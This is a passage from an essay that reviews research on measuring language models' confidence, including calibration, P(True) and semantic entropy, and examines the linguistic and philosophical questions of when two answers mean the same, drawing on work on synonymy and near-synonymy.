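Hofweber and colleagues raise a version of the objection that this reply doesn't fully answer. A false belief is defective simply because it is false. But in a base model, which is trained only to predict text, a false representation that improves prediction works as it should, so they conclude that base models don't have beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the model's internal states, which may then count as beliefs. On this view, a base model could track the truth very well and still have no credences.

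Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that model outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. In their example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, depending on what the speaker intends. If they are right, a model's "yes" isn't assent, and the ratio doesn't measure belief. But they allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. A number can therefore indicate how likely an answer is to be right as its readers understand it, and calibration tests whether it does.

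### Asking the model how sure it is

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that models could often estimate whether their answers were correct. More recent results are less encouraging for models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented each of the four options in MMLU questions either as the assistant's answer or as the user's. Six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

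A number that changes with the apparent speaker isn't purely a measure of confidence in the content. A person might reasonably treat having said something as weak evidence that it is true, but here the researchers had attributed both right and wrong answers to the model, and its extra confidence in them made calibration worse.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether a model might use hedges such as "perhaps" in its own way but consistently. For 13 models on 11 datasets, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing each hedge, which they estimated by checking how often fresh samples contradicted the sentence. With GPT-5, the average for a hedge was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order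 across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when unhedged sentences were excluded. Liu and Cohan treat agreement between samples as the model's real confidence, an assumption that Keeling and Street question.

### Calibration relative to a choice of classes

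Sampling can also repair the first quantity in the table, by adding up the probabilities of all the sentences that give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues make the grouping explicit with a collapsing function *B*, which assigns every possible output *z* for a question *x* to one of a finite number of classes. The probability of a class *k* is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} P(z \mid x).$$

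The model's answer is the most probable class, *k*\*, and its confidence is the probability of that class. *B* also assigns the reference answer *y* to a class. The model is calibrated relative to *B* if, for every level of confidence *c*,

$$P\big(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\big) = c.$$

This is ordinary calibration, applied to classes of answers.

Class probabilities cover fewer claims than assent does. They measure confidence in rival answers to one question, but they are a poor measure of confidence in the other claims those answers entail. For example, a model asked about the visibility will almost never answer "below 900 km", so that claim gets almost no probability even after answers are grouped by meaning.

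They also depend on *B*. In the harbour log, the model gives "fog" a probability of 0.5, and "mist" and "poor visibility" 0.25 each. Its confidence is 0.5 if *B* keeps the three apart, 0.75 if *B* merges "fog" and "mist", and 1 if *B* merges all three. If real log entries in such conditions follow the same proportions, the model is calibrated under all three groupings. If *B* puts every answer in one class, any model is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration therefore can't show that a grouping is the right one.

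#### Why predicting tokens might produce it

Training penalises a base model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. That penalty splits into a part for the class and a part for the wording within the class:

$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\log \pi_x(B_x(y)) - \log P(y \mid B_x(y), x).$$

Suppose the model is 70% confident on some questions but right only 60% of the time. We could lower its confidence to 60% by scaling down the probability of every string in its top class by the same factor and scaling up the probabilities of all the others. This would preserve the relative probabilities of wordings within each class and reduce the average penalty by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to *B* exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its average penalty.

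The rest of Nakkiran and colleagues' argument is less secure. They assume that a well-trained base model has already made any improvement that is easy to learn, then ask when this improvement is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "a Paris-type answer" less likely, it has to change its first token, before the rest of the answer exists. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up with such an answer. They prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if these estimates were available throughout the answer. They also prove weaker versions of these later steps, but not the whole argument.

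The theory predicts calibration in base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective, or with chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first and usually can't predict beforehand what answer it will reach.

#### What the experiments found

To test this, the researchers ran base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, SimpleQA harder factual questions, GSM8K school-level maths problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly competition-level maths problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the maths problems, with chain-of-thought. The researchers gave five worked examples with each question and sampled 50 answers to each at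 a temperature of 1. They ran over 650 evaluations in total.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and model size made little difference. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, though this seems to depend on the kind of tuning. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained only to imitate example answers remained fairly well calibrated, and the overconfidence appeared in a version also trained on preferences between answers.

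Chain-of-thought made models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, often by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, though it could make up only a modest share of the 50 samples, so that share often understated the probability that the answer was right.

These results fit awkwardly with the view that only models trained for truthfulness have beliefs. The best-calibrated models were the base models, which Hofweber and colleagues say have no beliefs. Either calibration isn't evidence of belief, or their standard for belief is too strict.

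#### Content before wording

The equally good results for phrases and sentences suggest that the model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend much on how it will word it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more directly on GSM8K. They gave base Qwen2.5 models a small add-on trained to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be spread over the classes. Across five model sizes and three answer styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted that spread well. The poor cases were chain-of-thought answers and full-sentence answers from the smallest model.

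So when a base model answers directly, information about the content of its answer is usually available before the first word. This information is about how often the model would give each answer, for example "Paris" in 60% of runs and "Rome" in 40%, so the model may not have chosen an answer yet. The test shows that an add-on can learn this split, but not that the model uses it, and a correlation over 15 combinations is modest evidence for the mechanism.

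The result also depends on how *B* is implemented. For factual questions and for maths answers in full sentences, another model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each reply to a canonical short answer. On the factual questions it then merged answers such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". This assumes that every reply contains one short answer and that nothing else in the reply matters. The assumption is fairly safe for quizzes and sums, but "probably Paris" may become "Paris", and "fog, or perhaps mist" has to go into a single class. *B* also sorts the reference answers, so wrongly merging two answers can raise both confidence and measured accuracy while leaving calibration intact. The experiments show that models are calibrated over the classes Qwen3 produces, which match meanings only as well as its extraction does. Semantic entropy relies on a similar grouping, so it depends on the quality of that grouping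 too.

### Long reasoning and newer models

A later benchmark, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the finding about chain-of-thought. It covers 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 open models, including several trained to reason at length. The paper compares four measures on the instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The models stated their confidence with a few high values, which in instruction-tuned models had no visible relation to accuracy. P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, and a measure that multiplied confidence over tokens fell towards zero in long answers. Only agreement between the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated, even after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

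Part of the conflict may come from the methods. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, so the model's reasoning ended in a yes or no instead of one of many possible answers. They also summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. An underconfident model can score well on this measure if its accuracy rises steadily with its confidence, but Nakkiran and colleagues would count it as miscalibrated. The theory only gives conditions under which to expect calibration, so finding calibration elsewhere doesn't refute it. Müller and colleagues warn that agreement misleads when a model repeats the same mistake, when a question has several readings, or when the grouping is wrong. Wrong grouping is unlikely with multiple-choice options and numbers, but more likely with open questions.

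Other researchers have tried to correct for the effects of reinforcement learning. One idea is to use the base model's confidence, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that long reasoning may differ too much from what the base model would write for that model's probabilities to be informative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the training by adding a reward for calibration over meanings to the usual reward for correct answers. The calibration reward alone can change how much the samples agree without making more of them correct, so its weight starts low and grows during training as correct answers become more common.

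## Semantic entropy and the premises it rests on

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after a program has grouped those that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to predict which questions a model will get wrong from the model's own samples, without labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. In both papers, semantic entropy is meant to measure doubt about content but not doubt about wording. Whether it does so depends on several premises about meaning, only some of which the papers defend.

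### From samples to a single number

The program samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and sorts them into groups. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and a second model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other. If both do, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.

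The judge sees the question as well as the answers. A bare "Paris" entails nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital of France. As the judge, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and prompted it to choose among the same three labels.

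The program then adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy over the groups. If *P*(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the strings in group *c* for a question *x*, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

Both papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two models that answer the question about France.

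| Answers | Probabilities | Entropy of the strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "Rome", "London" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the first row, every answer means something different, so grouping them doesn't change the entropy. In the second row, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form a group with probability 0.9, and the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33.

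The amount that disappears has a simple description. If *C* is the group that a string *S* falls into, then

$$H(S) = H(C) + H(S \mid C).$$

Semantic entropy is *H*(*C*), which leaves out *H*(*S* | *C*), the variation within groups. In the second row, that variation is 0.62 nats, all from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Leaving it out does no harm there, because the two answers differ only in wording. But if a program puts "fog" and "mist" in one group, semantic entropy also leaves out all of Ben's doubt about the visibility.

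#### Estimating it from ten answers

The program estimates each group's probability from the strings it sampled. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages −ln *P*(*c* | *x*) over the groups found, weighting each equally. For the second row of the table, that would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. The 2024 version rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, then weights each group by its probability. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that this change gave much better results.

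A discrete variant of the method can be used when a model's token probabilities are not available. It replaces *P*(*c* | *x*) with the share of samples in the group, so if nine answers out of ten mean "Paris", that group gets 0.9. This variant performed about as well as the full method.

Ten samples miss an answer with a probability of 0.1 about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If that happened in the second row of the table, the discrete estimate would be zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those not yet seen, and reports more accurate entropies. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reserves some weight for unobserved answers and also reports better results.

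### What the two papers found

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from 2022, on TriviaQA and on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage. With their largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. This was a small gain over ordinary entropy with a correction for length, which reached 0.80 and 0.75. Much of the information was in the number of groups, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA. The model's ten answers there fell into 1.9 groups on average when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

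Farquhar and colleagues reported a larger gain in their 2024 paper. They asked six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families to answer questions from five datasets in one short sentence each. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and school arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The models tested are now several generations old.

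One likely reason for the larger gain is that full sentences can be worded in more ways than the one-word answers typical of TriviaQA. If the method works by removing variation in wording, it should help more with full sentences. But according to the blog post, bugs had also made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, so the two papers don't give a clean comparison of short and long answers.

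Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may begin with the person's family in one version and her career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. The discrete variant separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

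### The argument behind the method

The step from these calculations to a warning about an answer can be set out as five premises.

1. When we decide whether to trust an answer, the doubt that matters is about its meaning, not its wording.
2. Two answers mean the same if, given the question, each entails the other.
3. This relation is transitive: if *A* means the same as *B*, and *B* the same as *C*, then *A* means the same as *C*. It therefore sorts answers into separate groups.
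4. The groups are rival answers, so at most one of them is right.
5. Probability spread over several groups shows doubt about what is true, and probability concentrated on one group shows confidence.

If all five hold, high semantic entropy is a reason to distrust the answer.

Few people would dispute the premise about trust, at least for quiz questions. Transitivity holds for strict entailment, but a judge that also accepts near-equivalents can match each answer in a chain to the next and still reject a match between the first and the last. Kuhn and colleagues concede in an appendix that their groups can therefore depend on the order of the answers, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice. The premise about rivals fails when one answer is a less specific version of another, as "1998" is of "1 October 1998".

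Both papers acknowledge that theories of meaning are contested, but add that many of the complications can be set aside for a specific model and use. They also advise care in comparing very different models and contexts. Setting the complications aside is reasonable when the answers being compared are like "Paris" and "It's Paris", which philosophers will agree are the same answer even if they disagree about what meaning is. Whether a given use produces only such pairs has to be checked.

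### Does mutual entailment capture sameness of meaning?

If a content is a set of possible worlds, two contents that entail each other are the same set, and the second premise is true by definition. A known problem with this definition is that "seven is prime" and "eight is even" are both true in every possible world, so they entail each other even though they differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues treat mutual entailment as both necessary and sufficient for sameness of meaning, while Farquhar and colleagues treat it as necessary but note that it doesn't always guarantee the same meaning. For short answers to a single question about contingent facts, the difference rarely matters, and it matters more whether the judge can recognise entailment.

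#### Checks by hand

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA by hand. The judge agreed with 92.7% of their TriviaQA labels and 95.5% of their CoQA labels. These figures come from sensible, mostly short answers. At a temperature of 1.5, many samples were nonsense, and the judge's accuracy fell to 61% in a separate check of 100 cases.

Grouping answers by meaning worked much less well in a medical study. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, sampled ten answers from GPT-4o to each of more than 1,600 questions adapted from the membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Three specialists examined the groups for 105 of the questions. They counted a grouping as successful if all the answers in each group meant the same thing and no two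 groups shared a meaning. Only 30% of the 105 groupings were successful.

The grouping was often wrong, but semantic entropy was still useful. Over the whole set, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's tokens are on average.

The two figures differ partly because the 30% comes from a stricter measure. Sorting ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all belong together and 45 if no two do. A judge that is right on 92.7% of pairs, with independent errors, gets 16 comparisons in a row right only about 30% of the time. The figures are therefore closer than they seem, although the two studies used different judges and questions, and errors are unlikely to be independent.

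Many grouping errors also have little effect on AUROC, because it depends only on how questions rank. A question whose five meanings are split into seven groups would rank near the top either way. The experts' verdicts on the most common answer fit this explanation, because nearly all the useful information was in whether the ten samples formed a single group. The most common answer was right on 90% of the questions with one group, 11% of those with two, and 5% or fewer of those with more.

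Some of this contrast may come from the scoring. The study counted an answer as wrong when two groups tied for the largest, and ties are common when answers scatter. When the experts judged the sample with the lowest perplexity instead, the pattern was much weaker: 57% of answers were right when the samples formed one group, 37% when they formed two and 50% when they formed three. The published version of the study, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, reports AUROCs of 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity on the expert-checked questions. That gap is probably too large because, according to the methods section, the two measures were scored on different answers. The comparison over all the questions is safer, because accuracy there was about 50% whichever way the answer was chosen.

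#### A better judge

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the judge is the limiting factor in these methods. They divide each method into an operator, which scores how far two answers agree, and an aggregator, which combines the scores into one number. In semantic entropy, the operator is the entailment judge, and the aggregator is the grouping followed by the entropy formula. Researchers have mostly worked on new aggregators and borrowed operators from other tasks.

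To test the borrowed operators, Hoche and colleagues built sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. An entailment model gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to sentences on similar subjects. It wrongly rated contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact as similar, with a mean of 0.91.

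Given the question, the short answer and the long one do entail each other. The model failed to detect this, so the 0.29 doesn't count against the second premise itself. Other errors involve context. Farquhar and colleagues found that their program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The two terms are close enough for many purposes, but only "brain" is the right answer to that question.

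Hoche and colleagues then trained their own operator. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and had another model mark them as correct or incorrect. They grouped these into triples, each with two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. They trained an encoder to produce more similar vectors for the two correct answers than for a correct and an incorrect answer. The encoder reads the question together with each answer.

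They put this operator into seven existing measures and tested each on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 cases. Semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 on average, and the best measure reached 0.759. When they retrained the operator without the question, that measure dropped to 0.742 and was lower in all 18 combinations, which supports the "given the question" part of the premise. The choice of wrong answers mattered more. With wrong answers taken from other questions, the same measure reached only 0.705, presumably because the encoder could tell the answers apart by topic.

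The evidence that the operator matters is strong but limited in two ways. The baseline used an entailment model as the judge, not a large chat model like the one in the 2024 paper, and its score of 0.610 is far below the 0.790 reported in that paper on other models and datasets. So we can't tell from this experiment how much a trained operator would add to the 2024 version. The operator was also trained on the assumption that all correct answers to a question share one meaning, which is false for questions with several acceptable answers.

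More generally, a high AUROC does not show that a grouping tracks meaning. An operator that put all correct answers in one group and each wrong answer in a group of its own would predict errors extremely well, yet it would count two copies of the same wrong answer as different. Farquhar and colleagues also let performance guide their choice of test. For the biographies, they counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They paired this looser rule with DeBERTa, the judge that gave the best AUROC on their training data. This is a sensible way to build an error detector, but it gives less support to the claim that the detector works because it groups answers by meaning.

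Hoche and colleagues say that their operator has learned to judge whether two answers are the same, not whether they are correct. In their example, it assigns a similarity of 0.975 to two ways of saying that the capital of France is Paris, and 0.980 to two ways of saying that it is Madrid. This is only one question, but it is the right kind of test. It also shows that a faithful grouping must put repeated errors together, so ten answers that all say "Madrid" form one group and the semantic entropy is zero.

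### What agreement shows about the truth

Spread in a model's answers supports a stronger conclusion than agreement does. If the groups are rivals and at most one is right, an answer drawn at random is no more likely to be right than to fall in the largest group. For example, when a model says "Paris" half the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10%, at least half its answers must be wrong, whatever the capital of France is. Agreement doesn't guarantee that any answers are right, since a model that always says "Rome" has no spread and is always wrong.

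Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Unsupervised clustering sorts data by similarity, without labels for the correct groups. They argue that semantic entropy does the same with answers. It measures how consistent a model is with itself, so it can't detect a "confident hallucination", a wrong answer that the model gives every time. They make the same objection to P(True) and to measures that treat the answers as a network, although P(True) assesses a single answer, so "clustering" describes it only loosely.

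They also compared the questions each measure flags as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of school science questions. They took the top 10% by semantic entropy and the top 10% by P(True). Of the questions on at least one list, only 8% were on both. For two lists of that length drawn at random, the figure would be about 5%. The two measures can hardly be estimates of the same quantity, even if each predicts some errors.

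#### The reply that the method detects only arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulation, an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude errors that a model has learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, and deception. In a University of Oxford news item (2024), Farquhar says that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

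This works as a defence of the published claim, and it makes the fifth premise much easier to accept. If an arbitrary answer is one that changes between samples, then spread over meanings shows arbitrariness almost by definition, and the only thing left to test is how often arbitrary answers are wrong. But the premise is now narrower, because although spread is still a warning sign, its absence shows only that the model isn't guessing afresh each time.

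Chen and colleagues anticipate a related reply, that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. They accept the distinction between belief and truth but say that a measure is no use as a safeguard if it accurately reflects confidence in a falsehood. They add that researchers already treat these scores as a guide to truth, because they use AUROC to test the scores against whether the answers are right. This seems a fair criticism of how people use the scores, but it doesn't show that semantic entropy measures belief badly.

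The reported results don't show how many confident errors semantic entropy misses. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79. Suppose every right answer has zero entropy, as do 42% of wrong answers, while the other wrong answers have more. The AUROC is then 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, since a tie counts as half. This detector would catch 58% of errors perfectly but couldn't distinguish the rest from right answers. A detector that was moderately good on every kind of error could have the same score.

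Farquhar and colleagues offer evidence that arbitrary errors are a large share of the total. Their trained classifier could in principle have spotted other kinds of error too, yet it scored lower than semantic entropy. This evidence is weak, because the classifier may simply have been poor. Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test: set the detector to flag fewer than 0.1% of right answers, then count how many wrong ones it catches.

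#### Doubt that the samples don't show

A model can also give consistent answers while its internal state indicates doubt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its sampled answers to a maths question all gave the same wrong result, so semantic uncertainty was low, but its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. This resembles Cleo, whose log entries hide her doubt. The case is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such doubt is.

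The amount of spread also depends on the temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while the 2024 paper used 1. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fixed temperatures like these give badly calibrated confidence over meanings, and that fitting a single temperature improves both the calibration and the resulting entropy. Readers therefore need the sampling settings to interpret a semantic entropy value as an amount of doubt.

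Another way to look for confident errors is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add the disagreement between models to the disagreement among one model's own samples. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers, and found that disagreement between models flagged confident failures that a single model's samples had missed. This can only work when the models don't share the mistake, and a common misconception in their shared training text is likely to produce the same wrong answer in each.

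## Near-synonyms and the differences of meaning they carry

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are easy to group because they have the same content. "The nurse made an error" and "The nurse made a blunder" are harder to group. In both, the nurse got something wrong, but "blunder" also suggests stupidity or carelessness. Anyone who designs a program to group answers by meaning has to decide whether that suggestion is part of the content or only the wording.

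### Whether any two words mean the same

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two words mean exactly the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he wanted to define sameness of meaning without appealing to abstract objects such as "senses". Comparing only words' extensions, the sets of things they apply to, would wrongly make "unicorn" and "centaur" synonyms, because both apply to nothing. Goodman therefore also compared the extensions of compounds containing the words. For example, some pictures are unicorn-pictures but not centaur-pictures, so these compounds have different extensions. On his definition, two words mean the same only if they have the same extension and so does each pair of matching compounds.

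No pair of words meets this standard. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is true of nobody, but Goodman counts it as a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description, so those two compounds differ in extension. The same construction works for any two different words. Goodman accepted this result and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree. Two words that differ only in contrived compounds like these are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

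The argument doesn't help much with grouping answers. It requires only that the words be different, so it doesn't show whether they differ in anything a speaker could be right or wrong about. If we gave a separate group to every answer that the argument counts as non-synonymous, semantic entropy would equal the entropy of the strings.

Gardner (2009), in *Meaning and Interchangeability*, defends exact synonymy with a different test. Two predicates are synonymous if swapping them never changes the truth value of a sentence, including sentences with "necessarily" or "believes that" but excluding quotation. Goodman's trick treats a phrase as an object made of particular words, which is close to quoting it, so a defender of Gardner's test could exclude it. Even "groundhog" and "woodchuck", which name the same animal, can still fail the test, because someone who learned the words separately could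 believe that she has seen a groundhog but not a woodchuck.

Linguists also think exact synonyms are rare. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, cite the view that they tend not to last, because a spare word either falls out of use or picks up a new nuance. The few candidates are mostly technical terms and dialect pairs. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, describes this as the consensus in semantics. But the linguists' claim covers every difference in use, including tone, and swapping words that differ only in tone could leave a sentence's claim about the world unchanged.

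### Not foggy, just misty

In 1986 the linguist D. A. Cruse separated these cases by truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. "Violin" and "fiddle" are what he called cognitive synonyms, because swapping them can change a sentence's tone but not its truth conditions. "Foggy" and "misty" are near-synonyms in his narrower sense, because swapping them changes the truth conditions, though the two sentences remain similar.

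His test is to assert one word while denying the other. "It wasn't foggy last Friday, just misty" makes sense. "The meeting didn't commence at noon, it just began then" makes no sense as a report of the facts, so "begin" and "commence" are cognitive synonyms. The test needs some care, because people also use "not" to reject a word's tone. Someone who says "He isn't skinny, he's slim" may be objecting to "skinny" as impolite.

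Cruse also used the phrases "not exactly" and "more exactly" to find where near-synonymy ends. If someone asks whether there was a fog, "Not exactly, more of a mist" is a natural reply. "My father's a policeman, or more exactly, a butcher" is odd because the two jobs are too different for one to be a refinement of the other.

Cognitive synonyms entail each other and near-synonyms in Cruse's sense don't, so his test is close to applying the rule in semantic entropy by hand. Both group "begin" with "commence" and separate "foggy" from "misty". Edmonds and Hirst object that dividing words by truth conditions fails to describe the most interesting differences, such as those of implication and emphasis. They use "near-synonym" for both of Cruse's categories, as the rest of this section does.

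### A shared core with differences around it

Edmonds and Hirst were working on machine translation and text generation. A program that translates the French word *bévue* has to choose among "error", "mistake", "blunder", "slip" and several others, none of which is an exact match. To choose well, it needs a description of how the words differ.

Their definition of near-synonyms depends on the level of detail used to describe a word's meaning. They call this granularity, and it is unrelated to how specific an answer is. In an absurdly coarse description, any two words are synonyms because each denotes a "thing". In a finer one, even apparent synonyms may differ. So we can decide whether two words mean the same only after setting the level. Near-synonyms share everything that can be described above that level and differ only in what needs a finer description.

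Edmonds and Hirst suggest setting the level by comparing languages. If several languages have reasonable words for a concept, the concept probably isn't specific to any one of them, and each language's words for it form a cluster. The German *Wald*, for example, covers what English speakers call a forest and some of what they call woods. The shared concept is a tract of trees, and the words differ in the exact size and wildness they imply.

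The words in a cluster share a core meaning, which they convey in any context. A particular word may also imply, suggest or stress peripheral concepts. Edmonds and Hirst describe these by comparing the words in the cluster with each other. For example, a forest is larger and wilder than woods, but no fixed size separates the two. Hirst (1995), in *Near-synonymy and the structure of lexical knowledge*, had already preferred such comparisons to an account based on prototypes, or typical examples.

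They sort the differences into four kinds.

| Kind | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Denotational | What the word states, implies or stresses about the situation | Wine "seeps" continuously but "drips" intermittently |
| Stylistic | Formality, force and similar features | "drunk" and "inebriated"; "ruin" and "annihilate" |
| Expressive | The speaker's attitude or emotion | "skinny" and "slim"; "daddy" and "father" |
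| Structural | Which other words it can combine with | People face a "daunting task", not a "daunting job" |

Only denotational differences are directly about the situation being described. A structural difference can force the choice of word even when the speaker has no view on the matter.

#### Error, mistake, blunder, slip and lapse

The main example is a cluster of words from a dictionary of synonyms. Their core meaning is that a person does something that deviates from the proper course. The table shows what each word adds to that meaning.

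| Word | Cause or character of the act | Blame and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| error | None specified | Medium blame, medium criticism |
| mistake | Misconception; weakly, accident | Sometimes medium blame; mild criticism |
| blunder | Usually stupidity | High blame, severe criticism and a pejorative attitude |
| slip | Accident | None specified |
| lapse | Inattention; weakly, accident | None specified |

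Each denotational entry in Edmonds and Hirst's lexicon names a concept and records how often, how strongly and how directly the word conveys it. "Blunder", for instance, "usually" conveys stupidity, with medium strength and by implication. They took the frequency terms from lexicographers because nobody had a good theory of how context affects these implications.

In an example in the main text, "blunder" always implies blame, but in the full appendix entry, as in the dictionary, it only sometimes does. This matters for confidence because we could reasonably treat blame as part of the claim if the word always implied it, but if it only sometimes does, we would need more context to decide whether the speaker was blaming anyone.

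### Why one concept or one scale isn't enough

Treating the words in a cluster as plain synonyms discards these differences. WordNet, a large lexical database, puts near-synonyms into a single node, so a program that relies on it has no basis for choosing between "error" and "blunder". Giving every word its own concept instead would require concepts such as "small face-saving deliberate untruth" for "fib", and still more for words in other languages. Such systems also define a concept by conditions that always hold, so they can't represent blame that a word only sometimes implies.

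Near-synonyms are hard to place on a scale of similarity because they differ in several respects at once, and there is no obvious way to weigh one difference against another. Edmonds and Hirst ask whether a big, wild forest is more like a small forest that is just as wild or a medium-sized one that is tame. When they compare "mistake" with the French *bavure*, an unfortunate error often made by the police, the two entries share only two of five denotational dimensions.

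Their program, I-Saurus, does score near-synonyms, but only after someone has specified what the word should convey. For simplicity, it assumes that the dimensions are independent. In one example, John has said something untrue, and the word for it should be informal, imply that the untruth was insignificant and deliberate, and express disapproval of John. "Fib" scores highest at 3.00, followed by "lie" at 2.13. On deliberateness and disapproval alone, "lie" scores 1.63 and "fib" 1.00. The ranking therefore depends on what the speaker wants to convey.

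Some measures of model confidence turn each sampled answer into a vector and average the distances between the vectors. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that answers with the same meaning can have different vectors, so these measures can indicate uncertainty when the answers differ only in wording. It recommends grouping the answers by meaning first, then measuring distances between groups. Grouping deals with rewordings, but someone still has to decide whether near-synonyms belong in the same group. Distance alone can't settle this, because a difference in formality might produce the same distance as a difference in blame.

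### What switching between two words can show

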